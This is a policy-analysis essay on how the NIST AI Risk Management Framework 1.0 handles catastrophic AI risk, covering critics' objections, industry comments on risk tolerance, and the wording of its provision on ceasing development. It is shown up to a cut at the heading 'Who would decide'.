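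Other subcategories make this oversight less likely. MAP 1.1 mentions society and the planet, MAP 5.2 covers feedback from outsiders about unanticipated impacts, and MEASURE 3.1 covers tracking unanticipated risks (NIST added the word "unanticipated" to MEASURE 3.1 after the second draft). But the company decides which subcategories to use and, to a large extent, which outsiders to consult.

Even if the first company noticed the danger, its managers would have a reason to rate the risk low, because a delay would cost the company money while most of the harm from a pandemic would fall on other people. Schuett and Anderljung worried that some organizations would engage only superficially with low-probability, high-impact risks and treat the framework as a box-ticking exercise. They recommended an internal audit function to check whether the framework was working. Version 1.0 does not call for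 internal audit, but it encourages organizations to evaluate their own progress periodically, and MEASURE 1.3 covers assessments by independent assessors or by internal experts who were not front-line developers.

The broad wording still has some practical value. A manager cannot dismiss the biologist's concern as outside the framework's scope, and the biologist can cite a sentence in which a federal agency says development should cease. The wording helps people already worried about extreme risks more than it prompts others to look for them.

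The Berkeley researchers supplemented the general wording with their own guidance. In the letter, they told NIST they planned to keep updating that guidance to fit the framework, including version 1.0. Barrett and colleagues issued the revised guidance on February 23, 2023, four weeks after NIST released the final text.

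## The view that the text names extreme risks but gives no means of managing them

In their revised guidance, Barrett and colleagues credited NIST with prompting organizations to think about risks to whole societies. They added that NIST had so far treated catastrophic risks more as a challenge than as a subject for detailed guidance. Other critics are harsher. Taken together, their case against the framework has five parts:

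- NIST mentions catastrophic risks but does not define them.
- Each organization sets its own risk tolerance.
- Each organization may choose which subcategories to apply.
- Nobody checks what it has done.
- Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the organization.

Each of these might be harmless alone, but together they would let the company that profits from a system decide how much danger everyone else has to accept. Critics emphasize different parts of this argument, and some parts look weaker when checked against the framework's text.

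### Criticism of the drafts

Some of the criticism predates version 1.0. When NIST first requested information in 2021, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute asked for risk assessment and ranking methods suitably sensitive to unlikely but severe risks.

Chaudhari made a similar request in *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks*, a post on the Foundation for American Innovation's blog dated June 27, 2022. The post summarizes an anonymous comment that Chaudhari had already sent to NIST. It concerns the initial draft of March 2022, not version 1.0, which NIST released seven months after the post.

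Chaudhari argued that COVID-19 showed the danger of failing to prepare for unlikely disasters, and wanted NIST to make such risks "a central element" of the framework. Chaudhari's examples include autonomous weapons that attack civilians, and cyberattacks on AI systems that support decisions in energy, transportation or healthcare. Chaudhari also worried that the United States and China might race to deploy AI cyberweapons without precautions.

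The article asks for attention to catastrophic risks but does not propose a procedure for managing them. NIST partly responded, since the next draft mentioned catastrophic risks and version 1.0 mentions misuse. But one sentence about catastrophe hardly makes it a central element, so the article's main request remains unmet.

The ACLU, a US civil liberties group, commented on the second draft and asked for more guidance on whether to build or deploy a system at all, including on alternatives that do not use AI. It also wanted NIST to address the conflict between organizations' desire for profit and the different amounts of risk that people in a society tolerate. In version 1.0, NIST says that everyone involved shares responsibility for determining whether AI is an appropriate or necessary tool, and MANAGE 2.1 covers considering viable non-AI alternatives.

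### No definition and no method

The complaint about the missing definition is correct, and other standards show that NIST could have written one. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2010 standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission for safety-related electronic systems. The standard has four levels of consequence: minor injuries are "negligible", major injuries "marginal", one death "critical", and multiple deaths "catastrophic". It also names levels of likelihood, from "frequent" (more than 1 in 1,000 per year) down to "incredible" (less than 1 in 10 million).

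This scale would have been easy to borrow but would not have helped much with extreme risks, because it would put a crash that killed two people in the same class as a pandemic.

*CORTEX* (2025) makes a second complaint, that the framework is "fundamentally descriptive" because NIST does not prescribe a way to combine risks, compute an overall score or simulate tail risk (rare outcomes at the far end of a distribution). This criticism is accurate, but *CORTEX* describes the framework less carefully elsewhere, listing five functions that include "Monitor" and "Document" but not GOVERN.

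*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) makes the broader complaint that developers of frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems, apply few of the principles that safety-critical industries have refined over decades. Its proposed framework has four components: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. These correspond roughly to NIST's MAP, MEASURE, MANAGE and GOVERN functions. NIST therefore already had much the same outline, but critics find that it lacks detail.

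### Tolerance, and the comparison with aviation and nuclear power

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that NIST recommends defining risk tolerances but gives little guidance on how to define or use them. In several other industries, regulators set numerical risk tolerances.

| Industry | Limit | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing: at most 1 in a billion per flight-hour | Koessler and colleagues |
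| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public: unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000 | Koessler and colleagues |
| US nuclear power | Damage to a reactor's core: expected less than once in 10,000 years | Wasil and colleagues |

NIST sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk for any kind of AI, arguing that what is acceptable depends heavily on context. Wasil and colleagues consider this one of the framework's two main shortcomings, along with its voluntary status. They want regulators to set thresholds and developers to show in advance that their risks fall below them. Their examples include a maximum probability of 1 in 100,000 for AI escaping human control and 1 in 1,000 for AI causing an unprecedented concentration of power.

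They offer these numbers only as illustrations, and the numbers would need more work. Without a stated period, a developer could not tell whether 1 in 100,000 applied to each year or to the whole life of a model. They "agree strongly" with NIST on the cessation provision, but would ideally have a regulator apply it.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) objects that an organization can comply fully with the framework and still not know whether a system is safe enough for a hospital or a power grid. Aviation regulators, by contrast, issue airworthiness certificates.

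This criticism is slightly unfair to NIST, because under MEASURE 2.6 and MANAGE 1.1 an organization does have to decide whether a system is safe enough. But each organization measures safety against its own tolerance, so two companies could reach opposite answers about the same system. The contrast with aviation is also too sharp, because there too someone has to estimate the risk of a crash before comparing it with the limit of 1 in a billion. The main difference is that in aviation the regulator sets the limit.

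An organization's freedom to set its risk tolerance is also limited. Sector rules take precedence where they exist, and the cessation provision gives catastrophic risks as an example of unacceptable risks. The UC Berkeley *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) takes this to mean that NIST "strongly suggests" treating catastrophic risks as unacceptable.

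That reading is reasonable, and if it is right, NIST does set one limit. But the limit depends on an undefined word, and each organization judges for itself whether it has reached the limit.

### Limits of the comparison

NIST could not simply have copied the numbers from other industries. A 1975 US nuclear study was the first large-scale use of fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes, and event trees, which trace an initial fault forward to its possible outcomes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that these methods rely on engineers being able to identify in advance most of the ways a system might fail. They are poorly suited to AI models whose abilities surprise their developers.

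The older industries also learned from their accidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, which would leave no chance to learn in the same way.

Koessler and colleagues share some of this caution. They describe estimates of AI risk as "still highly unreliable" and recommend that, for now, companies rely mainly on capability thresholds. These are limits based on what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a weapon.

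The comparison therefore shows that NIST set no limit, but it does not show that a trustworthy one was available in January 2023. Even without accident data, NIST could have asked organizations to justify their risk tolerance, but MAP 1.5 calls only for them to document it.

### Optional subcategories and missing checks

Critics are also right that organizations can choose among the subcategories, as NIST itself says. The best reply is that the subcategories depend on one another. NIST describes the outcomes of MAP as the basis for MEASURE and MANAGE, and MANAGE 1.2 ranks risks partly by impact and likelihood. A company that skipped MAP 5.1 would therefore have little to rank, although it could skip MANAGE 1.2 as well.

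The claim that nobody checks needs more qualification, because MEASURE 1.3 calls for assessments by independent assessors or internal experts. These are a real but weak safeguard against a team assessing its own work, since colleagues from another department can carry them out. The subcategory also calls for consulting outside experts and affected communities only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a company that tolerates more risk can consult fewer people.

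Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024), in *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, suggested how to strengthen this. They wrote to NIST for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, while the agency was preparing a companion document on generative AI. Under MEASURE 1.3 and GOVERN 5.1, they wanted developers to give outside assessors enough access to the model and enough authority over how they test it. They also wanted developers to have:

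- plans for responding to dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, with thresholds that would trigger a response
- several layers of protection that would not all fail for the same reason

Even a well-informed assessor may not be able to change the decision. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw this lesson from past disasters. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers warned repeatedly about launching at temperatures below those the rockets were designed for, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept the warnings from stopping the launch. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department found in a stress test that the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. The department responded by changing assumptions in its model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

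Both organizations had internal experts of the kind that MEASURE 1.3 describes. Kroll and colleagues conclude that permission to raise a concern is not enough, and that an organization has to agree beforehand to treat the concern as decisive. NIST does not ask for that. (Kroll and colleagues are not natural allies of those who fear extinction from AI. They reject questions about AI "as a disaster in itself" and think such fears draw attention away from real systems.)

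Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, make a similar argument using the example of nuclear power. They cite research on Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that people had strategically overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge" while following formal procedures. They call the framework a strong foundation but propose six improvements for the next version, including guidance on avoiding this behavior, templates for good governance, and a requirement to document how risks are traded off and why.

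One of the six requests, to include diverse expertise, is already largely met by GOVERN 3.1 and MAP 1.2. The request for templates is more persuasive. Kierans and colleagues find no clear template for governance and reporting at frontier developers in either the framework or NIST's 2024 generative AI profile.

They suggest certification by a federal body. Such an outside check would help, but having regulators did not prevent the disasters at Fukushima and Boeing. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 had already worked well in a military tanker. The subsystem differed in important ways on the MAX-8, but Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences, and fatal crashes followed.

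Courts might also do some checking. US courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not only by what is common, and Kierans and colleagues argue that this could give NIST's voluntary guidance legal weight. They cite a 1932 case in which a court found a breach of the duty of care because a tugboat had no working radio receiver, even though many tugboats lacked one. A state can also write the framework into its law. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) reports that Colorado's original AI Act let companies cite the framework in their defense, but that the state repealed and replaced the act in 2026.

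A more accurate criticism would therefore be that the framework requires no outside check before a system is deployed, even though a check after deployment is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

### Harm to outsiders

NIST does take account of people outside the organization. MAP 5 covers impacts on communities and society, and MEASURE 3.3 covers ways for affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes. In its discussion of the framework's audience, NIST also says that advocacy groups and people who might be harmed can "designate boundaries for AI operation".

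But NIST does not say that a company must respect those boundaries. Reports and appeals also work best for harms that happen often and one at a time. A job applicant whom a system wrongly rejects can appeal, and the company can fix the system before it rejects many more. If the first report concerns a pandemic, the company may have no chance to fix the system before it does widespread harm.

The deeper problem is that a company may have too little incentive to prevent damage far greater than its own worth. In an invented example, a company worth $20 billion has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $20 million because it cannot lose more than it is worth. A precaution costing $100 million that removed the risk would therefore be well worth it for society but not for the company.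 The company could record all of this accurately under MAP 5.1, find the risk within its own tolerance, and release the model without the precaution.

Kroll and colleagues describe a case where voluntary limits do work. Large technology companies often give an online service an "error budget", a set amount of failure they will accept, and delay new features when the service exceeds it. Managers have reason to respect the budget because outages hurt the company. When safety conflicts with a company's interests, Kroll and colleagues think the pressure has to come from outside, for example from regulation.

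Lawsuits would supply only part of that pressure, because the $20 billion company could not pay for $1 trillion of damage even if a court found it at fault. Nuclear power has the same problem. US law caps operators' liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry, but as Kierans and colleagues observe, the cap does not limit the harm itself.

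## The view that risk thresholds should be left to each organization

NIST chose not to specify how much risk is too much, and gave its reasons in sections 1.2.2 and 1.2.3 and in Appendix D. Several companies and trade bodies supported that choice in comments on the 2022 drafts, though some of them also wanted more help setting thresholds than version 1.0 gives.

### The reasons in the text

In section 1.2.2, NIST calls acceptable risk "highly contextual and application and use-case specific". It depends on the law, on norms that industries, communities and policymakers set, and on each organization's priorities and resources, and it changes over time. Organizations should therefore start with any existing criteria in their sector or profession. Where none exist, they "should define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves.

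NIST promised slightly more in the second draft, writing that the framework "equips organizations to define reasonable risk tolerance" (as quoted in the Consumer Technology Association's *Comments on NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, 2022). In version 1.0, NIST says only that organizations can use the framework to manage risks once they have defined their tolerance. The later wording is more accurate, since NIST offers little help in defining it.

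NIST also changed the warning in section 1.2.3 about trying to eliminate all risk. In the second draft, it wrote that "incidents and failures cannot be eliminated". In version 1.0, it wrote that "not all" of them can be, which leaves room for an organization to rule out a particular failure altogether. Both wordings are reasons not to demand zero risk, but they are compatible with setting a limit, because any limit above zero allows some risk. US aviation regulators, for example, tolerate a very small chance of a failure that brings down an aircraft.

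Appendix D lists the qualities NIST wanted the framework to have, including being voluntary, pro-innovation, non-prescriptive and neutral between legal regimes. A numerical risk threshold set by NIST would fit badly with legal neutrality. A company in a country with a stricter legal limit would have to reconcile the two, and a company in a country with no legal limit might treat NIST's threshold as if it were law.

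NIST's best reason is probably that AI systems vary too much for a single probability threshold to suit them all. A florist can accept a chatbot that gives 1 customer in 100 the wrong delivery date, but nobody should accept a frontier laboratory's model that has a 1 in 100 chance each year of helping someone start a pandemic.

However, a limit can apply to a kind of harm instead of a kind of system. A cap on the yearly chance of killing 1,000 people would never affect the florist. The UK's nuclear limits work roughly this way, since they concern the death of a member of the public. The variety of AI systems is therefore a strong argument against setting one tolerance for every harm, but a weak argument against capping the risk of the worst harms.

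A defender of NIST could reply that the florist would still have to show that the chatbot was below the ceiling. Amazon Web Services raised a similar concern about burden when it proposed adding a paragraph to the second draft's section on risk tolerance, which said that measuring qualities such as robustness may not be worthwhile for low-risk systems. NIST did not add the paragraph, but it acknowledges that small and medium-sized organizations may face different challenges from large ones. Showing that the chatbot is below the ceiling need not take much work, because the florist could answer in one line that it has no plausible way of killing anyone.

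### An agency that works by consensus

Another argument for leaving risk thresholds to each organization rests on how NIST developed the framework. When NIST (2022) released the initial draft, it described a "consensus-driven, open, transparent, and collaborative process". More than 70 organizations and individuals appear in NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework*, among them Visa, Northrop Grumman, the Recording Industry Association of America and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted prisoners. A group this varied might agree that organizations should record the impacts of their systems, but it would be much less likely to agree on a tolerable number of deaths.

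Even if there were agreement on a number, NIST might be the wrong body to announce it. How much danger the public should accept in return for a new technology is a political question, and NIST has no power to regulate AI companies. In its *Comment Template for Draft Plan for Federal Engagement* (2019), which concerned an earlier NIST plan for AI standards, Microsoft asked the agency to distinguish its work more clearly from that of Congress and other agencies. Microsoft wrote that standards "are distinct from the act of creating new laws or policy".

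This argument explains why NIST set no binding limit, but not why it gave so little advice on how an organization might choose its own. A technical agency could have provided that advice without making the political decision.

### What companies and trade bodies asked for

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest US business lobby, gave the firmest support for leaving thresholds to organizations. Its *C TEC RFI RMF Initial Draft* (2022) "strongly agrees" that organizations should define their own risk thresholds and urges NIST to avoid "policy judgments". Its response to the second draft, *CTEC RFI Response RMF 9 29 22* (2022), takes the same position and also asks NIST to address the limited resources of smaller companies. The Consumer Technology Association wrote that acceptable risk "will always be use-case specific".

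Others accepted that organizations would choose their own tolerance but wanted NIST to help them do it:

- The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade body for technology companies, asked for criteria that would help organizations set thresholds, and complained that these were still missing from the second draft. It did not want NIST to label particular uses or whole sectors "high-risk". If NIST could not fit criteria into the framework, ITI wanted it to start a separate process for writing them.
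- Microsoft, in its comments on the initial draft, said that tolerance would vary but that "there is a baseline that all organizations will have to meet". Systems should not cause significant harm and should comply with local law. The baseline would differ between scenarios, and NIST should help organizations identify it for each one. Commenting on the second draft, Microsoft (2022) asked for more guidance on calibrating thresholds, and for examples of evaluating risks that are hard to assess precisely.
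- Google's *Request for Information* (2022) observed that there was little common understanding of how organizations should establish risk thresholds. Google supported NIST's plans for a companion document, benchmarks and metrics.

Version 1.0 contains neither the criteria ITI requested nor the baselines Microsoft requested. These requests matter because they came from industry, which might have been expected to prefer full discretion. They also support part of the critics' case, that NIST could have said more about how to choose a risk tolerance without imposing one. Microsoft's baselines resemble the shared limit that critics want, although Microsoft proposed no numbers.

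ITI and the Chamber also suggested judging an AI system's risk without a fixed number, by comparing the system with the people or older systems it replaces. In version 1.0, NIST says that managing the risks of such systems requires some baseline for comparison, but that this is difficult to systematize because AI systems do different tasks from humans and do them differently. The method suits the hospital that compares its software's errors with its nurses'. It is much less useful for a model that could give thousands of people expert help with a weapon, because there is no existing service to compare it with.

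Two AI laboratories raised longer-term dangers without proposing any threshold. DeepMind argued in *DM feedback on the NIST AI RMF second draft* that in many areas the field was not yet mature enough to design appropriate regulatory requirements, and that voluntary norms could come first and "mature into regulatory requirements" later if needed. It also wanted NIST to encourage deliberation about complex longer-term risks from advancing AI. OpenAI warned in its *Comments on the March 17, 2022 Initial Draft* that as systems became more powerful, the risks from alignment failures "could be substantial". It asked NIST to make alignment a guiding principle, which NIST did not do.

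### Industry comments on stopping development

The second draft already contained the cessation provision, so companies had a chance to object to it. Amazon Web Services, BSA (a software trade body), the Consumer Technology Association, DeepMind, ITI, Microsoft and the Chamber all sent letters on that draft, and none asked NIST to delete the provision. These seven letters are a small share of the comments, and organizations that didn't object may not have supported the provision, but the letters contain no sign of a campaign against it.

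Two of the seven were concerned that work might stop for a different reason, that a risk had not been measured. ITI argued that missing data did not justify stopping all work on a technology or all use of it, as ITI (2022) had already said of the initial draft. The Consumer Technology Association did not want a lack of measurement to halt development automatically. Both asked NIST to say that an unmeasured risk is not necessarily "high or infinite".

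NIST's sentence in version 1.0 is more balanced than the requested one, because under it a company cannot treat missing data as proof of either danger or safety. NIST did not add a statement that missing data should not halt development.

NIST also made tolerance more important by changing the wording of the cessation provision. The second draft, which UC Berkeley researchers quoted in their letter, referred to cases where a system "presents the highest risk", while Version 1.0 refers to "unacceptable negative risk levels". An organization can identify its highest risk by ranking its risks, but to judge whether a risk is unacceptable it needs some idea of how much risk it would accept.

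### Contexts where the framework may not apply

Leaving risk tolerance to organizations assumes they can define it, and NIST admits that this may not always be true. Businesses, governments, academics and civil society are still debating how to weigh harms and costs against benefits. To the extent that difficulties in specifying tolerance remain, NIST writes, "there may be contexts where a risk management framework is not yet readily applicable". This statement applies to any risk management framework, including NIST's.

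NIST does not name any such contexts or say what an organization should do in one. A company could take the sentence as permission to carry on without the framework. But a company that has not specified a risk tolerance cannot show under MEASURE 2.6 that its remaining risk is within that tolerance, so it could equally conclude that its system is not ready to deploy. The second reading fits better with the rest of the text, because NIST suggests in the Playbook that a "no-go" may be appropriate when mapping the risks is prohibitively difficult. However, NIST does not extend that suggestion to difficulty in specifying a tolerance.

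Is extreme risk one of these contexts? Not knowing how likely a disaster is differs from not agreeing on what likelihood is acceptable, and NIST's admission concerns only the lack of agreement.

Almost everyone would reject a 1 in 100 chance each year that a commercial model kills a million people, but would not close a laboratory over a chance of 1 in a trillion. People disagree about the wide range in between. Wasil and colleagues' illustrative limit of 1 in 100,000 for AI escaping human control falls within that range, and the risks that a frontier company actually has to decide about might too.

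The text also gives a reason not to exclude extreme risks entirely. In the next section, NIST lists the presence of catastrophic risks as a case where development should cease. NIST would have had little reason to include that example if it thought the framework did not apply to such risks.

Extreme risk seems to be partly such a context. A laboratory can still look for ways its model could cause a disaster, test for them, document what it finds, and stop in a clear case. In an unclear case, it has no agreed tolerance to compare the risk against, yet NIST's approach leaves that comparison to the laboratory.

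### Harm that other people bear

The main objection to this view is that an organization's risk tolerance may not match that of the people it puts at risk. NIST defines risk tolerance as the organization's own readiness to bear risk. If a company's model contributed to a pandemic, most of the harm would fall on other people, who might not accept a risk that the company would. The ACLU raised this difference in tolerance before NIST finished the framework.

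NIST comes close to conceding that an organization's tolerance for risk may not match that of the people who bear it. Section 1.2.2 mentions the level of risk acceptable "to organizations or society", as though the two could differ, and section 1.2.3 says that residual risk "directly impacts end users or affected individuals and communities". Yet each organization measures residual risk against its own tolerance. NIST's remedy is for the provider to document residual risk, which will inform end users about possible harm. This lets users decide not to use the product, but it gives no choice to others the product might harm, such as someone who catches a disease it helped to create.

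NIST's wider guidance on technology risk has the same difficulty. In October 2026, the agency published a draft of *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), on bringing such risks into an organization's overall risk management. The announcement, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (NIST, 2026), lists super intelligence among the fields covered and says the approach lets organizations express risks in "financial, mission, and reputational terms". A private company using these terms might record a pandemic only as a loss of money and reputation, although a public agency could count harm to citizens as damage to its mission.

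Outsiders can at least give feedback, but the trade body BSA asked for changes that would loosen this requirement. BSA's *Comments on NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) proposed that GOVERN 5.1 cover feedback from people "external to the team that developed or deployed the AI system", which would include colleagues elsewhere in the company. Version 1.0 uses that phrase. BSA also wanted the need for outside consultation under MEASURE 1.3 to vary with the risk of the system. NIST instead tied it to the organization's risk tolerance. This is worse for outsiders, because BSA's version would have called for more consultation on more dangerous systems.

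The usual reply is that NIST never meant the organization to make the final decision, since existing rules take precedence over its own risk tolerance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce described this arrangement well when it said that organizations should be able to "plug" outside standards into the framework. On this account, legislators and sector bodies decide how much risk the public should bear, and NIST provides a procedure for staying within that limit.

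Leaving risk thresholds to each organization is reasonable, and better than having a standards agency set them alone. It works best where a regulator already exists, as in aviation or medicine, and less well for a general-purpose model, which a hospital, a bank and a student may all use and which belongs to no one sector. If no legislature has set a limit for such a model, the developer's risk tolerance only has to be "reasonable", which NIST does not define.

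Industry still wants the framework to remain voluntary. BSA's *Industry Groups* (2026) describes a letter of February 12, 2026, in which ten trade bodies, including ITI, the Consumer Technology Association and the American Bankers Association, asked the Secretary of Commerce to preserve the framework's core structure during the current revision. They called the framework "robust, flexible, voluntary, and risk-based". If the request were granted, any limit on catastrophic risk would have to come from somewhere other than NIST, such as a legislature.

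## When development should stop, who decides, and how stopping would work

The cessation provision in section 1.2.3 is the closest thing in the framework to a limit on catastrophic risk. Whether it works as a limit depends on a handful of words, and NIST changed several of them between the second draft of August 2022 and version 1.0.

### How the provision changed

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) raised the idea of stopping before the provision was written. It describes the MAP function as a source of information for several decisions, including the decision "to stop development or to refrain from deployment". An organization would make that decision by comparing the AI system with the status quo and weighing benefits, costs and risks. NIST did not name any risk that should be enough to decide the question by itself.

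The initial draft of March 2022 discussed risk thresholds, but Schuett and Anderljung found the discussion too vague without examples. By August, NIST had written the cessation provision, which listed three situations in which work should stop. NIST edited the provision again for version 1.0.

| Second draft | Version 1.0 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "In some cases where" | "In cases where" | Stronger |
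| "the highest risk" | "unacceptable negative risk levels" | Mixed |
| Three situations, with no introduction | "such as where", then the three situations | Stronger |
| "negative impacts are imminent" | "significant negative impacts are imminent" | Weaker, but more sensible |
| "sufficiently mitigated" | "sufficiently managed" | Weaker |

The draft's phrase "some cases" would have let a company agree that its system presented the highest risk and still say that it didn't have to stop, but Version 1.0 removes that option.

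The words "such as" also widen the provision. The draft seemed to give a complete list, but version 1.0 gives the three situations as examples, so an organization should also stop for other kinds of unacceptable risk. One example might be hospital software that will probably injure several patients over the next year, even though no injury has happened yet and none is imminent.

Adding "significant" narrows the provision, but the draft wording was hard to take literally because nearly every system has some imminent negative impact. If a florist's chatbot is about to give a customer the wrong delivery date, that alone should not oblige the florist to switch it off.

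Changing "highest" to "unacceptable" made the provision depend on risk tolerance. As a result, a florist whose highest risk is trivial does not have to stop development, but a frontier developer can also decide that none of its risks is unacceptable.

The last edit could matter most because it changed the condition for ending a stop from mitigating the risk, in the second draft, to managing it, in version 1.0. MANAGE 1.3 in NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* lists four possible responses to a risk: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. Mitigating a risk makes the harm less likely or less severe. Transferring it moves the cost to someone else, such as an insurer, and accepting it means going ahead with the risk as it stands. The same options were in both drafts, which the UC Berkeley researchers quoted in their letter. Under version 1.0, a company could argue that it has "managed" a catastrophic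 risk by insuring against it or formally accepting it.

NIST may not have intended this. Elsewhere in its discussion of risk, it changed "risk mitigation culture" to "risk management culture", so an editor may just have been making the wording consistent, although section 1.2.2 still refers to "mitigating negative AI risks". Either way, "sufficiently" is now the only word in the sentence that could rule out accepting a catastrophic risk and carrying on.

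### Two readings of "unacceptable"

NIST says that development should cease when risk levels are unacceptable, but unacceptable to whom?

One reading, the fixed-limit reading, is that a catastrophic risk is unacceptable whatever the organization thinks of it. The grammar supports this reading. "Such as" normally introduces members of a class, so the risk level is unacceptable when catastrophic risks are present, just as it is when severe harms are occurring. It would be odd to tell a company already causing severe harm to check its risk tolerance before stopping.

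On the other reading, a catastrophic risk is unacceptable only if it exceeds the tolerance that the organization has set. The surrounding text supports this reading. NIST says in section 1.2.2 that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", and a fixed ban on catastrophic risks would come close to prescribing one. The provision also refers to risk "levels". NIST uses the term to combine probability with magnitude, so a very unlikely catastrophe might still have a low risk level.

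A sentence in the Playbook also supports the tolerance reading. Under GOVERN 1.3, NIST says that "AI risk tolerances range from negligible to critical", where critical covers risks that can lead to irredeemable losses. Taken literally, this means an organization's tolerance could extend to irredeemable losses of human life. The wording is probably loose drafting, because under MAP 1.5 NIST applies the same phrase to levels of risk, not to tolerances.

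NIST also moved the provision. In the second draft, it was in the section on risk tolerance, shortly after the sentence about organizations defining a reasonable tolerance for themselves. There it looked like an exception, since organizations could choose their own tolerance but should stop in these cases. In version 1.0, it is in the section on setting priorities, and "unacceptable" refers to the tolerance that each organization chooses. The fixed-limit reading is therefore easier to defend for the draft than for the final text.

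The two readings also differ on benefits. Travers, in *Comments on the 2nd draft of the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, asked NIST to mention "risk avoidance" in the provision, since risk managers use that term for a decision not to proceed when risks outweigh benefits. NIST did not add the term there but uses it in the Playbook. Under MAP 1.3, NIST says organizations can feel confident in avoiding a system whose risks outweigh its advantages.

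The cessation provision does not mention benefits, so if it is read as setting a fixed limit, a developer could not justify continuing by citing diseases its model might help cure. The developer could make that argument if the limit is read as depending on its risk tolerance, because NIST ties tolerance to an organization's objectives, and a company with very ambitious objectives may be willing to accept a lot of risk.

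The fixed-limit reading seems better. On the tolerance reading, the example of catastrophic risk adds almost nothing, because a company that had already found a risk to be above its tolerance would not need NIST to tell it that the risk was unacceptable. But the tolerance reading is reasonable, and a company that adopted it could still truthfully say it was following the framework.

The choice between the readings may not matter in clear cases. Where no sector rules exist, an organization's risk tolerance should be "reasonable", and a tolerance that let a company run a serious chance of killing a million people would be hard to call reasonable. The readings give different answers when the probability is low or experts disagree about it.

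### What "present" could mean

Hardly any event has a probability of exactly zero. If the fixed-limit reading counts a catastrophic risk as present whenever a catastrophe is possible, the risk is present in every capable model, and all work on such models should have stopped when NIST released the framework. NIST cannot have meant this, especially as it begins the same section by warning against attempts to eliminate risk entirely.

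So "present" has to mean something more than "possible". There are a few candidates.

One reading of "catastrophic risks are present" is that the risk exists in the system as it now stands, not only in a future version. This fits the other two examples, imminent impacts and harms that are actually occurring, and it fits section 1.2.1, where NIST contrasts risks at one stage with latent risks that may grow later. But this reading doesn't settle how likely a catastrophe must be, because a present-day model can also have a tiny probability of causing one.

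Another is that the probability is above some minimum. This would solve the problem, but NIST gives no minimum. It also gives no numerical definition of catastrophe, whereas some later laws do.

A third possibility is that "catastrophic" describes the risk as a whole and not only the harm. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1 trillion chance of killing 10 million people. The harm would be catastrophic, but the risk would not, because the expected number of deaths is only 0.00001. This reading is consistent with NIST's definition of risk, but whoever rates the risk would still have to decide when the combination of probability and magnitude was high enough to be catastrophic.

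The most usable meaning is probably that there is specific evidence the system could cause a catastrophe, such as a test result, a near-miss or a detailed expert analysis. An organization can apply this without choosing a number. The florist can carry on because it has no such evidence. A developer would have some if its model had just done well in a test of weapons knowledge.

However, this reading rewards a company for not testing. A developer that never tests its model for dangerous biological knowledge will have no test results that give it a reason to stop. NIST partly addresses this by saying that being unable to measure a risk does not make the risk low. But choosing not to measure a risk is different from being unable to, and the cessation provision does not mention testing.

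### A model that could help a novice make a pathogen

The following case is invented, including the figures. A developer has trained a language model but has not released it. The developer asks 40 people with no training in biology to write a plan for producing a dangerous virus. Twenty use the model, with its safeguards turned off, and twenty use only a search engine. Specialists judge that 8 of the plans written with the model would probably work, compared with 1 of the others.

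The developer's advisers then estimate that the model, if released, would have between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of contributing to an outbreak that killed more than 1,000 people. The range is wide because nobody has much data on such events.

On the fixed-limit reading, the developer must decide whether the harm would be catastrophic and whether the risk is present. An outbreak that kills thousands of people would presumably be catastrophic, although NIST does not say so. There is specific evidence that the risk is present, because the model made novices much more successful at planning. The developer should therefore stop, and it does not have to decide whether 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000 is the better estimate.

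People in the company could still dispute the evidence by arguing that a novice with a good written plan might fail to make the virus in the laboratory, or that 40 people are too few. These objections are reasonable, but they concern what the test shows, not how much danger the company is willing to accept on other people's behalf.

On the tolerance reading, the developer has to compare the estimate with its own limit. Suppose that limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an outbreak this large, which lies inside the advisers' range. Two managers applying the same policy to the same evidence could then reach opposite decisions. One who wants to release the model can use a figure near the bottom of the range and find the risk acceptable, while a more cautious one can use a figure near the top and find that the company should stop.

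If the company had never set a limit, the tolerance reading would give no answer, and the cessation provision would not clearly apply. MEASURE 2.6 would still be an obstacle to deployment, but the company could keep developing the model.

Under the provision, which covers development as well as deployment, the developer should stop until it can manage the risk. But managing the risk takes more work on the model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. If all development had to stop, the developer could never meet the condition for starting again. NIST does not explain how to resolve this, but the sensible interpretation is that the developer should stop making the model more capable and stop preparing to release it, while continuing to work on safeguards.

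The provision applies where "an AI system" presents unacceptable risk, so stopping work on one model does not prevent a company from building others. A developer could shelve this model and start training a larger one, which might be even better at biology, without violating the wording.

### Who would decide

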